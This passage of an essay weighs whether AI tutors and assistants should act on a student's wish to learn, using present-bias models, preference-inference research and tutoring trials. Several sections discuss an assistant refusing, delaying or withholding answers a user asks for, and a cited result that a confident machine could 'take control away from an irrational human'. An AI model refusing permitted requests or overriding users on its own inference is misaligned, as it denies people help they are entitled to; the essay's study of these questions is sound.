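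Carrera and colleagues then gave some people information that made them more aware of their bias. In the simple model, this awareness should increase demand for commitment, but it reduced demand. Perhaps some people realised they would break the contract and pay the penalty anyway. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall, and that a small payment for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

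Uptake of commitment contracts is therefore a poor measure of how many people sincerely want to improve. Few smokers signed, though most wanted to quit at some point, and many gym-goers signed both a contract to go more and a contract to go less. O'Donoghue and Rabin add that behaviour can look like commitment when it isn't. Someone who always buys small packets of snacks may be protecting herself from overeating, or she may wrongly expect each time that she won't want many.

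People can also make rules for themselves with no penalty for breaking them. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026) describes programming students who wrote their own contracts for using AI. The contracts helped most of them make better decisions, but others dropped rules they valued because the AI was such an easy alternative. In the model, such a promise helps only if breaking it is unpleasant enough to count as friction, and for some of these students it evidently was not. The researchers suggest that these students may do best to avoid AI entirely for now.

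People who do not foresee their bias need help most and are least likely to ask for it. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), Laibson discusses how organisations can supply the discipline that people do not seek for themselves. Employers fix working hours and set the pace of work, and universities set deadlines and exams. A preference-satisfying AI has a harder task, because a naive student would tell it on Sunday that she needs no lock. She would refuse because her forecast is mistaken. The AI could correct the forecast by showing her how earlier weeks went, but the gym experiment suggests that she might still refuse.

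### Which view of the evening is right

Calling the student's view on Tuesday a bias assumes that her view on Sunday is the right one. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that economists have "no agreed-upon welfare criterion" for such cases. They favour judging her choices as if β were 1, which amounts to adopting the view she holds in advance. Others have proposed that one course of action is better than another only if the person prefers it at every point in time. This rule can't rank her options for a single evening, because her preferences on Sunday and Tuesday conflict.

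Over a whole term, the two views are closer than they seem. Suppose the student has 24 evenings of statistics ahead and compares studying on all of them with taking the answer every time. On any given evening, studying that night is worth 0.6 × 10 − 8 = −2 to her, and each later evening of study is worth 0.6 × (10 − 8) = 1.2. The total is positive if at least two evenings remain after that one. So on 22 of the 24 evenings, even while tired and tempted, she would rather study on every remaining evening, including that one, than take the answer on all of them. She would most like to take the answer tonight and study on all the other nights, but she will want the same exemption on each of those nights too. Defenders of preference-satisfying AI therefore have a reason to side with her wish to learn, even if they don't treat Sunday's student as the real one.

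The argument assumes that she has judged the effort correctly. If she is exhausted on Tuesday, the effort of studying might be 11 instead of 8, and the free answer would be the better choice even with a β of 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin list mispredicting one's future tastes among several tendencies that researchers can confuse with present bias. An assistant that confused the two could do harm. Adding friction of 3 gets the student whose effort is 8 to study, but the exhausted student takes the answer anyway and goes through the friction for no benefit.

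The model also treats effort only as a drawback. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) agree that people and other animals tend to avoid effort, but they review extensive evidence that it can also add value. People climb mountains and run ultramarathons partly because these things are hard. According to Inzlicht and colleagues, people place more value on things they have worked for, and they can also value the effort itself, sometimes before they have begun.

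If the student gets 3 units of satisfaction from struggling with a problem, the net burden of studying falls from 8 to 5. She will then study on Tuesday with no friction or tutor, even though she could get the answer without effort. Help may even be useless to her. An assistant that reduced the effort from 8 to 5 by breaking the problem into easy steps might also remove the satisfaction, leaving the net burden at 5. She would do better with an assistant that let her struggle and stepped in only when she was about to give up.

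It is uncertain how often people will find effort worthwhile. *Effort paradox redux*, a later chapter by Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, also reviews behavioural and physiological evidence that people minimise effort when they can, and an AI that supplies the answer makes that very easy. A student working on an assigned problem the night before it is due has less choice than a mountaineer, who picks the mountain and usually the day of the climb.

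## How an assistant could recognise and act on the wish to improve

A student with present bias may ask for an answer on Tuesday night and regret it on Wednesday. Another may send the same request because she has a fever, or because she never cared about statistics. To treat them differently, an assistant has to infer from each student's words and behaviour what she wants. It then has to act on the first student's wish to learn, even though her request conflicts with it.

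### What a biased person's choices reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out a person's goals from her behaviour. Like the Boltzmann formula, most methods treat a frequent choice as a preferred one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

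Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers a person's wants and weaknesses together. It considers many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how randomly they choose, how steeply they discount the future and whether they foresee their own impatience. For someone with discount rate k, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, so with k = 1 a reward one step away counts for half and a reward three steps away for a quarter. The program calculates how likely each possible person would be to act as the real person did, and adjusts their probabilities accordingly.

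The test cases are walks around a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. One walker sets off towards the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This is odd whichever she prefers, because the other branch was closer to where she started. It makes sense if she values the café more, but not by enough to resist doughnuts at the door, and did not foresee the temptation. Another walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop, which suggests she foresaw it.

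In the most relevant test, the same person eats doughnuts on two walks and reaches the café by the long route on the third. A program that doesn't allow for present bias infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gives a 0.59 probability that she prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café, give or take 7 points. That is too close to half to show that most people would think so, but it shows that many don't take the most common choice to be the preferred one.

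The long route reveals that the walker expects to be tempted. A student might similarly leave her laptop at home when she goes to the library, or work on a problem for twenty minutes before asking for the answer. A single request typed at eleven at night contains no such clue. When Evans and colleagues showed people one walk without describing the walker's tastes, people offered false beliefs and plain preferences as explanations more often than temptation. An assistant with no memory of previous evenings would also have little reason to suspect temptation.

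A program of this kind can find only the biases that someone has built into it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores learning them from data instead, because people's systematic errors may differ completely from those researchers have listed. Even with the right bias built in, a program may mistake a person's failure to act on a wish for a lack of strong desire. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which considers how an AI could act in a person's interests as a trustee does, notes that programmers must either assume a discount rate (how much less the person values later benefits) or fit one to the person's behaviour.

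The student's choices on Tuesdays, when her problem set is due, are not enough for an assistant to fit a model of present bias. In the simple model, she studies if βb is greater than the extra effort of studying compared with being given the answer, where b is the value she places on learning and β is the fraction of it that remains after her bias. Suppose one student values the learning at 10 and has a β of 0.6, while another values it at 6 and has no bias. βb is 6 for both, so they make the same choice every Tuesday, and an assistant that sees only those choices cannot tell them apart. On Sunday the effort is not yet immediate, so both students weigh it against the full value of learning. If studying takes 8 more units of effort, the first student plans to study and the second does not.

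### Three readings of one request

Even hearing from the student on every day of the week would not be enough. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a machine that knew what a person would do in every possible situation still could not work out from that alone what she wants.

They split a person into two parts. Her reward function R is how much she values each outcome, and her planner p, which includes her good sense and her biases, turns those values into actions. The machine observes only the resulting actions, p(R), which many different pairs of p and R could produce. The table shows three such pairs for the student who asks for the answer.

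| Reading | Worth of asking for the answer | Worth of working it out | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | She does whatever is worth most | Giving her the answer |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | She asks for answers whatever they are worth | Nothing in particular |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | She does whatever is worth least | Withholding the answer |

All three readings predict her request perfectly. One can reconcile any behaviour with any set of goals in the same way, by imagining a planner that ignores the goals and produces the behaviour anyway, so nothing the student does can rule out any goal. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the machine does for her, some goals that fit her behaviour would make its conduct at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

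Preferring the simplest explanation does not exclude the second and third readings, though they are silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the planner. All three readings do very well by this measure, because each adds only a line or two to a description of the student's behaviour. A sensible reading, on which she wants to learn but gives too much weight to tonight, also has to specify how strong her bias is and how it varies between situations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such readings are more complicated, but offer this as a conjecture. They prove that, for any reasonable programming language, each sensible reading has a mirror image of about the same length. In the mirror image of this one, she wants to avoid learning and chooses by the reverse of her real method.

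The student's friends can probably still tell what she wants, and they would often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as a lapse. They call these normative assumptions, and a machine needs some too. One such assumption might be that a person who regrets the same choice week after week would rather not make it.

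The proof does create a difficulty for Russell's proposal, in which human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, because someone has to supply the rule for interpreting that behaviour. If the designers assume that everyone wants to grow, the machine will infer a wish to grow in every student, including those who have no desire to learn statistics. They would do better to choose assumptions that allow the machine to conclude that a student doesn't want to grow. The assumption about regret does this, because a student who takes the answers and never regrets it would count as someone who wanted them.

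### Asking people what they want

An assistant could ask the student whether she wants to learn. Her reply is also behaviour, so the assistant has to assume that people's reports of their wishes are roughly true. That is usually reasonable, but wanting to learn sounds better than wanting to be finished, so some people will describe themselves as they would like to be.

Unassigned practice can be better evidence that a student wants to learn than her saying so, because someone who only likes the idea of learning is unlikely to do it. Suppose half the students on a course really want to understand statistics. When the assistant asks, 90 per cent of them say they do, but so do 70 per cent of the others. If a student says so, the probability that she means it rises only from 50 to 56 per cent. Now suppose that half of the keen students and a tenth of the others do practice problems that nobody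 has set. If she has also done some, and the two signs are independent within each group, the probability rises to about 87 per cent.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, doubt that follow-up questions are enough. They describe a student who asks an AI instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI might conclude that the answers would help her pass, that refusing would help her learn, or that it should explain the concepts and leave the answers to her. If it asks what she wants, it still needs some idea of what would count as a good enough reply. She might naturally reply "I want to do well", which fits all three conclusions.

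They also worry that a system can mistake its own suggestions for the user's values. After a long conversation, it is hard to separate what the user would have said unprompted from what she only agreed to. If an assistant asks "Would you like to really understand this?", many people who had not thought about it will say yes. If the assistant stores that reply as a lasting value, it may later withhold an answer from the user because of a wish it suggested to her.

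Edelman and colleagues instead recommend giving values a definite structure. One of their examples is Moral Graph Elicitation, an interview method introduced in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model asks people what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. In one case, participants considered how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. Some began with a reply such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they found that they were paying attention to things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph.

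In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people will accept the method for settling a shared policy, but it provides little evidence about whether one person's interview predicts what she will be glad of on an evening when she is tired.

An interviewer might ask the student about an evening when the work went well and what she noticed. "I could suddenly see why the two groups differed" is better evidence of an interest in statistics than "I want to be a person who is good with data". But the method keeps only criteria that are "not merely instrumental", which would exclude many genuine wishes to improve. A nurse who wants to learn statistics only because a better job requires it has a real reason to learn, and an assistant should help her too.

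There may be no neutral way to check the result. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports a study in which an AI inferred people's values from their conversations with a chatbot, and researchers compared its findings with what people said about themselves. Where the two differed, they asked participants whether the AI had found a blind spot or got them wrong. A student who is told that she does not really care about statistics faces the same question, and she may be poorly placed to answer it.

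An assistant can ask a student better questions than whether she wants to learn statistics. Her wish to learn deserves priority only if she formed it with a fair idea of the effort, so the assistant could ask what she would give up for it and how last week's plan went. It could also ask why statistics is worth the trouble, which a daughter of engineers who studies out of guilt could not answer. When she doesn't feel like doing a problem, it could ask whether she would still like to be someone who works through them. These questions take her a minute or two, so an assistant cannot ask them every night.

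### Six ways to respond

Suppose the assistant has good reason to think the student wants to learn, and she asks for the answer anyway. The assistant could respond in at least six ways.

| Response | What the assistant must know | Can she override it? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | What she is asking for | She has no need to | She gets an answer every night and learns little |
| Ask which kind of help she wants | That she might prefer another kind | Yes, by choosing the answer | She has to decide when she is most tempted |
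| Offer a hint first | Where she is stuck | Yes, by asking again | The hint is poor, or she only needed a number |
| Delay the answer | When the work is due | Only by waiting or going elsewhere | She waits without working, or misses her deadline |
| Enforce an earlier commitment | What she agreed to and which exceptions she would allow | Only on the terms she agreed | Her circumstances have changed, or the terms were unwise |
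| Refuse | That she wants to learn and has no better reason to stop tonight | No | She uses another assistant, or it has misjudged her |

How sure the assistant needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier example, the student, on Sunday, valued an evening of study at 2 units and an evening with the answer given to her at 0. Suppose that a refusal leaves someone with no wish to learn 6 units worse off, because they have to get the result some other way. If everyone who wants to learn would study after a refusal, refusing does more good than harm only when the probability that the person wants to learn is above 75 per cent.

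A hint needs much less certainty. Suppose anyone who ignores the hint and takes the answer loses half a unit, and half of those who want to learn respond by studying. A hint is then worth offering whenever the probability that the user wants to learn is above 40 per cent. With the invented figures from the previous section, a student's statement that she wants to learn would justify a hint but not a refusal. If she had also practised without being prompted, that might justify either. These thresholds would be different for a doctor who needs a drug dose at once, because even the delay from a hint could be dangerous.

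An assistant is right to simply do what it is asked for most requests. People who ask for a menu translation or a spreadsheet formula usually want just that, and an assistant that looked for a hidden wish to learn in every such request would be very annoying. Simply complying is a poor rule only for someone who wants to learn but keeps giving in to the temptation to ask for the answer.

Asking students what kind of help they want works best when the request is ambiguous. Some students type "answer to question 6" out of habit and would be glad of an explanation, so one short question is enough to help them. But a tired student who knows she wants only the answer tonight will choose it, and after a week of the same question she will choose it without reading the other options.

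Unlike the other responses, a hint makes the work easier. A hint that gets the student past the first step might be enough to start her studying if she has no idea how to begin, but it won't be if she understands the method and faces forty minutes of arithmetic. Finding out whether students who accept hints learn more as a result would require trials.

A delay gives the temptation time to pass. After ten minutes the student might start working, or she might just watch a video. Unless the assistant knows who needs the answer urgently and who is merely impatient, the delay affects both in the same way. If the student has a deadline in the morning, a long delay has the same effect as refusing to help.

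An assistant that enforces a student's commitment does not have to decide which of her desires is the real one, because she decided that in advance. Exceptions are harder to handle. If she says she has a fever, the assistant cannot check whether she does. Accepting every excuse would make the commitment useless, but accepting none would make her work even when she is ill. She could allow herself a few answers each term without giving a reason, though a student who expects to give in later may use them up early.

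Refusing is the option that requires the assistant to know the most, and it may also be the least effective, because the student can always look for another shortcut. Copying from a classmate took enough effort to keep her studying, but opening another assistant takes almost none. Even an assistant that judged her perfectly could not hold her to her wish to improve if its competitors gave her the answer.

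### A learning mode with an off switch

A gentler arrangement is a learning mode that gives hints and questions until the student turns it off. On Sunday, she would like to study on Tuesday, so she turns the mode on. Suppose that turning it off takes one click, or 0.1 units of effort. On Tuesday, studying takes 7.9 units more effort than clicking and taking the answer, and she still values the learning at only 6, so she turns the mode off.

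The switch therefore lets people act on what they want in the moment. The mode can still help those who have started asking for answers without noticing, because the click reminds them of what they intended, but it doesn't help someone who remembers and wants the answer more.

The student would leave the mode on if she could turn it off whenever she liked but the change took effect a day later. On Tuesday night she would be deciding about Wednesday. Both the effort and the learning would be in the future, so she would value an evening of study at 0.6 × (10 − 8) = 1.2 and a free answer at nothing. She could still end the arrangement, but not in time to avoid that night's work.

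The notice period would also help the assistant recognise what she wants. If her interest in statistics faded and the learning became worth only 7, the same calculation would give 0.6 × (7 − 8) = −0.6, so she would turn the mode off for Wednesday. Someone who cancels a day ahead has probably lost interest, whereas someone who complains tonight but leaves the mode on for tomorrow is probably just tired. But a student who wrongly believes that she will study anyway may also cancel, because she sees no use for the mode.

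A day's notice is too long for the student with a fever, who needs an exception tonight, and users can get around it as easily as they can get around a refusal, by opening another assistant. But it suits people who want some help keeping to a plan and will put up with an occasional annoying evening.

### What companies ask of their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its AI assistant, Claude, to behave, and Anthropic uses the document in training. The company wants Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them and any unstated standards, and also to respect her autonomy and care about her wellbeing. The student's immediate desire is for the answer, and the final goal could be either to hand in the problem set or to understand it.

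The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may have no interest in learning to write it, in which case Claude can just provide it. But if the person has said that they want to improve their own abilities, as the student has, Claude has a reason to offer more than the answer.

It is less clear what Claude should do if she insists. Askell and colleagues want users to make the decisions that fall within their own lives. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should try to fix it as the user wishes. They want care for a user's long-term flourishing to be neither paternalistic nor dishonest, and they say that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. Together, these views support asking or offering a hint first, then giving her the answer if she still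 wants it. They give little support for refusing an adult who has changed her mind, though an earlier commitment might alter the balance. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to act as a good person would, which requires more than satisfying preferences.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also added guidance on memory and personalisation, which an assistant would need to connect Sunday's plan with Tuesday's request. Faithfulness to intent and human agency can conflict here, because the student intends to get the answer, but always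 getting it will leave her less able to do things for herself.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI that actively supports human flourishing, notes that the Model Spec ranks instructions from the platform, the developer and the user. Such a ranking offers one way to stop users from switching off a restriction. A university that builds a statistics tutor could tell the model not to give out answers, and a student could not override this by asking for them. The university would then be holding her to its own teaching policy, whether or not she shared it.

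Published intentions are a poor guide to what assistants do. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six habits, including encouraging learning, that the researchers think support people's control over their own lives. For each habit, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users. The researchers kept the 2,000 with the highest quality scores, then selected 500 varied ones. Another model marked the replies.

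On the learning tests, every reply started with ten points. It lost seven for giving a final answer, five for a method that required no thought from the user and four for asking no guiding questions, along with smaller deductions for other faults. In one test, a statistics student wants to understand why her adjusted R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits the data, falls as she adds variables. She asks the assistant to guide her without explaining it directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all ten points for asking what the measure penalises and suggesting that she add random variables to a small dataset to see what happened. Claude 3 Haiku, which explained the whole thing, got none.

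The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5 per cent. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 62.0 per cent, and GPT-5, the highest-scoring OpenAI model, scored 42.9 per cent. The typical reply explained every step and then stated the answer. The exact figures matter less than the pattern, because scores from the models used to mark the replies differed more for learning than for the other habits, and the newest models in the study date from 2025.

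The pattern is worse for the defence than it first appears, because the imaginary users had asked for guidance without the answer. The models only had to do as the user said, without having to recognise a hidden wish or refuse a request for the answer, and most of the time they did not do it well. The study doesn't cover the harder case, in which the student wants to learn but asks for the answer.

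In another test, closer to the student's case, imaginary users asked the model to make an important decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, and gave reasons why it should, such as stress. The average score for leaving the decision to the user was 39.2 per cent. The typical reply expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action. An assistant that treated the student the same way would solve the problem for her after remarking that she might learn more by trying it herself.

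### Whether holding people to their own wish is paternalism

An assistant is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's choice against her will and for her own good. Whether it is paternalistic to enforce the student's Sunday plan on Tuesday depends on which counts as her will, what she wanted on Sunday or what she wants on Tuesday.

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, the user authorises a system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals. In technocratic imposition, someone else defines those goals or enforces them on her. They compare good guidance to the work of a doctor or lawyer, whose clients rely on the professional's superior knowledge but make the final choice themselves. They also think anyone who prefers a system that simply follows instructions should be free to choose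 one.

On this view, an assistant that withholds the answer because the student asked it to is following her instructions. Forbidding such arrangements would also limit her freedom, since she could no longer get help keeping to a plan. If a friend promises not to give you cigarettes however much you beg, and keeps the promise, most people would say the friend was loyal.

A critic can reply that the comparison with doctors supports the opposite conclusion. A patient who agrees to an operation can still call it off, and a surgeon who then went ahead would commit a serious wrong. Likewise, if the student keeps the ultimate choice, the assistant should give her the answer when she asks, whatever she agreed to on Sunday.

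The surgeon, though, does something to the patient's body, whereas the assistant only declines to do the student's homework. The student is no worse off than if she had never had an assistant, and she can still look for help elsewhere. This reply is convincing for a statistics tutor, but it would be less convincing for an assistant that handled most of her work, money and correspondence, because its refusals would be much harder to avoid.

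The case for enforcement is weaker when the assistant has inferred the student's wish than when she has stated it. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an AI's memory could give long-term projects and reflective values priority over "impulsive requests". If the system decides which requests are impulsive without telling the student, she cannot object. They ask when an AI may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing, but leave the question open. They also draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to warn governments against "silent paternalism" in their rules for AI. An assistant that quietly gave worse answers to people it had judged lazy would deserve the same criticism.

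Satisfying preferences does not by itself stop a machine from overriding the person it serves. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a machine is confident about what a person values and she pursues it imperfectly, it can always serve those values better by overriding her. Such a robot, they write, "would take control away from an irrational human". They note that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination. A defender could add a student's wish to run her own life to the preferences the machine serves. The machine would then have to weigh that wish against her wish to learn, and it could misjudge either.

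Enforcement is therefore easiest to justify when the student made the commitment herself, knows it is in force and can end it with notice. A tutor that withholds an answer under those terms is hardly paternalistic. An assistant that only infers her wish can still offer a hint and explain why, because she is free to decline it. But refusing her the answer on the basis of an inference is paternalistic, even if the inference is correct.

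This restriction leaves out many of the people the defence most needs to reach, because students who do not foresee that they will give in are the least likely to ask for a commitment. A company could probably reach many of them by turning the learning mode on for everyone and letting people leave with a day's notice. But it would then be withholding the answer from a student on her first night because it believes that people want to learn, when she might never have told anyone that she did.

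## What happened when people were given coaches and tutors built to make them learn

The fifth premise of the defence is that people really grow when an assistant recognises their wish to improve and acts on it, but they may still learn nothing. Researchers have tested this premise by giving coaches and tutors to thousands of people. Their trials bear on three separate questions: whether people learn more with guidance than without it, whether they like it, and whether they use it when they are free not to. The statistics student might learn a great deal from a tutor when required to use it but never open it by choice, or she might enjoy a tutor that teaches her nothing.

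### A coach for people who had chosen what to change

The trial closest to the defence tested an app that coaches people in changing their own personalities. Stieger, Nißen and colleagues set out the plan in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (2018), and the results appeared in *Changing personality traits* (2021). Each of the 1,523 adults who took part chose to increase or decrease one of the "Big Five", the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, a later study of the same coach, 26.7 per cent wanted to feel less negative emotion, 26.1 per cent to be more conscientious and 24.6 per cent to be more extraverted.

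For three months, participants exchanged messages twice a day with a chatbot that gave them information, small tasks, feedback and encouragement. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* describes how the chatbot draws a person's attention to the gap between how she is and how she wants to be, and builds on her existing strengths. The chatbot also helps her understand why she acts as she does and gets her to practise new behaviour slightly beyond what she finds comfortable. Someone who wants to be more outgoing might begin by asking a colleague to lunch.

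People who used the coach reported more change in the trait they had chosen than people on a waiting list. This is encouraging for defenders, because the participants' goals resemble the wishes that the defence relies on. A person who wants to be more conscientious wants to be someone who gets down to work, which is partly a wish about her own motives. Participants also stated their goals before the coaching began, so nobody had to infer them from behaviour.

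However, the comparison relies on what people said about themselves. Someone who has spent three months working on her conscientiousness with an app has a reason to rate herself as more conscientious, whether or not she now pays her bills on time. Comparing her with people on a waiting list accounts for change that would have happened anyway, but it does not remove this reason to report improvement. The participants had also volunteered to change. One of the researchers said in Inverse's *Your personality sucks — scientists can change it* that people without such a goal "will not work on themselves". The coach can therefore help people who already want to improve, but these results give no reason to expect that it will make others want to.

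The personality coach also had an advantage over any statistics tutor, because nobody could ask it for the finished product. A chatbot can write a student's essay, but a student who wants to be more extraverted has to do the behaviour herself. Some participants presumably ignored the day's task, but that got them no closer to what they wanted. The trial therefore supports the premise that people can change by acting on a chosen wish, at least by their own account. It does not show what happens when the same machine could supply the result without the effort.

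### Whether guidance teaches

A tutor that guides students can look good merely because it is compared with a chatbot that does harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Students with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without AI. Other students used a version that gave only the kind of guidance a tutor gives. Oreopoulos and Low write in *One Click Away* (2026) that this version avoided the harm, while Liu, Christian and colleagues write more cautiously in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) that it partly mitigated it. Neither paper reports that the guided version put students ahead of classmates who practised without AI. The guided version would help a student who would otherwise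 have taken finished answers, but perhaps not one who would otherwise have worked alone.

Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye tested a chatbot designed to guide students in *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026). According to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the paper, 583 students on 12 analytics courses each practised with a search engine, standard ChatGPT or a guided version of ChatGPT. The guided version was the same model with an instruction of about 200 words to break problems down and supply background knowledge, but not to give the final answer.

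Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher than the search-engine group during practice but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam without AI. Students with the guided version scored 9.23 points higher than the search-engine group on the exam, and the benefit was still present weeks later. So in this study, guidance improved learning rather than only limiting the harm from AI. The guided students spent about 50% longer on each problem than those with standard ChatGPT. Each extra minute of practice was associated with about 4.3 more points on the exam for the guided group, but made no detectable difference for the standard group.

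The guided version in this trial helped students more if they already knew the course material. One would expect this from hints, since a student has to know something about hypothesis tests before a hint about choosing one can help her. An assistant that withheld the answer from a beginner might only leave her stuck, even though her wish to learn is as strong as anyone's.

Some of the other large gains came where students had little choice about using the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low describe a Harvard trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, in which undergraduates took one physics lesson in a well-designed class and another with an AI tutor built for the course. They learned roughly twice as much from the tutor, judging by a test straight afterwards, but The Hechinger Report notes that the researchers scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom. In Ghana, pupils who used a maths tutor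 on WhatsApp in two school sessions a week gained about 0.36 standard deviations. Both trials are evidence that an AI tutor can teach people who use it, but neither measured how many would use it unprompted.

A tutor can sometimes be useful without holding back help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after ten minutes of reading, and some could use it from the start. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a summary of the experiment, reports that access to the tutor generally raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. These students had a strong reason to learn the material because they would soon be tested on it. A problem set gives students a weaker reason to learn,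 since a copied answer looks much the same as one they worked out themselves.

Guidance can also improve students' work during practice more than their knowledge a week later. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of more than 6,000 middle-school students AI help with maths exercises. Students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they answered more accurately and recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. A week later, students who had AI help and also had to show mastery before moving on did best, but their gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated on one of the exercises they had practised. The tutor may have been teaching students slowly, or it may mostly have been helping them finish the question they were working on.

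The most discouraging result comes from the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 undergraduates, would have an AI tutor on their course websites. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 and only marginally significant. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for others.

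Students with access to the Maryland tutor also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Those who used it were more likely than classmates who didn't to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions. In about 74 per cent of requests to the tutor, students asked for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11 per cent involved practice or preparing for tests, and in under 1 per cent students asked for feedback on their own work. The tutor may therefore have replaced activities from which students would have learned more.

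Defenders can object that this was not a proper trial of guidance, because instructors could set the tutor either to teach directly or to coach, and the results mix the two. Thirty instructors is also a small number, and differences in how strictly they marked could account for part of the gap. But the trial does expose a risk that laboratory studies tend to miss, since they often compare the tutor with a textbook or a search engine. In a real course, students may use a convenient tutor instead of asking the lecturer or arguing with a classmate, even if the tutor never refuses a request.

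### What ten minutes of answers did

Liu, Christian and colleagues tested what happens when an AI gives people what they ask for and then becomes unavailable. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total, all recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

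People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent, while the comparison group solved 73 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone who could not do fractions could solve three with the AI's help. The AI group may therefore have included more people who were weak at fractions to begin with.

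The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before introducing the AI. The gap shrank, but the AI group still solved fewer of the final problems than the comparison group, 71 per cent against 77. It also skipped slightly more, 10 per cent against 7, though that difference could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76 per cent of the problems and skipped 8 per cent, while the comparison group solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent. Unaided performance was therefore lower in the AI group in all three experiments, and persistence was clearly lower in two.

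At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group said how they had used the AI. Their results on the final problems differed a good deal.

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, with no AI | – | 77% | 7% |

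The researchers warn that these differences are not necessarily causal, because people chose for themselves whether to take answers, ask for hints or ignore the AI. The results therefore don't establish that taking answers did the damage or that hints were harmless. The people who ignored the AI did better than the comparison group, which had no AI, even though neither group used one. Those who ignored it were probably more capable or more determined from the start, although the groups had performed about equally on the three easy problems. The people who asked for hints may have differed from the rest in the same way.

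The instructions may also explain part of the gap, because they may have encouraged the comparison group to persist. The researchers told that group to take their time and encouraged them to use pen and paper. They encouraged the AI group to use the AI and told them they could ask it for hints, answers or solutions.

Missed practice would be enough to explain much of the gap in performance. The comparison group had practised on all the earlier problems, while many in the AI group had typed "answer?". So even taken at face value, the results do not mean that ten minutes with an AI made people worse at fractions than they had been beforehand. The skipping needs a further explanation, and Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest two. People who have seen problems solved in seconds may come to find a few minutes' work unusually long. They may also miss the chance to find out what they can do by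 themselves.

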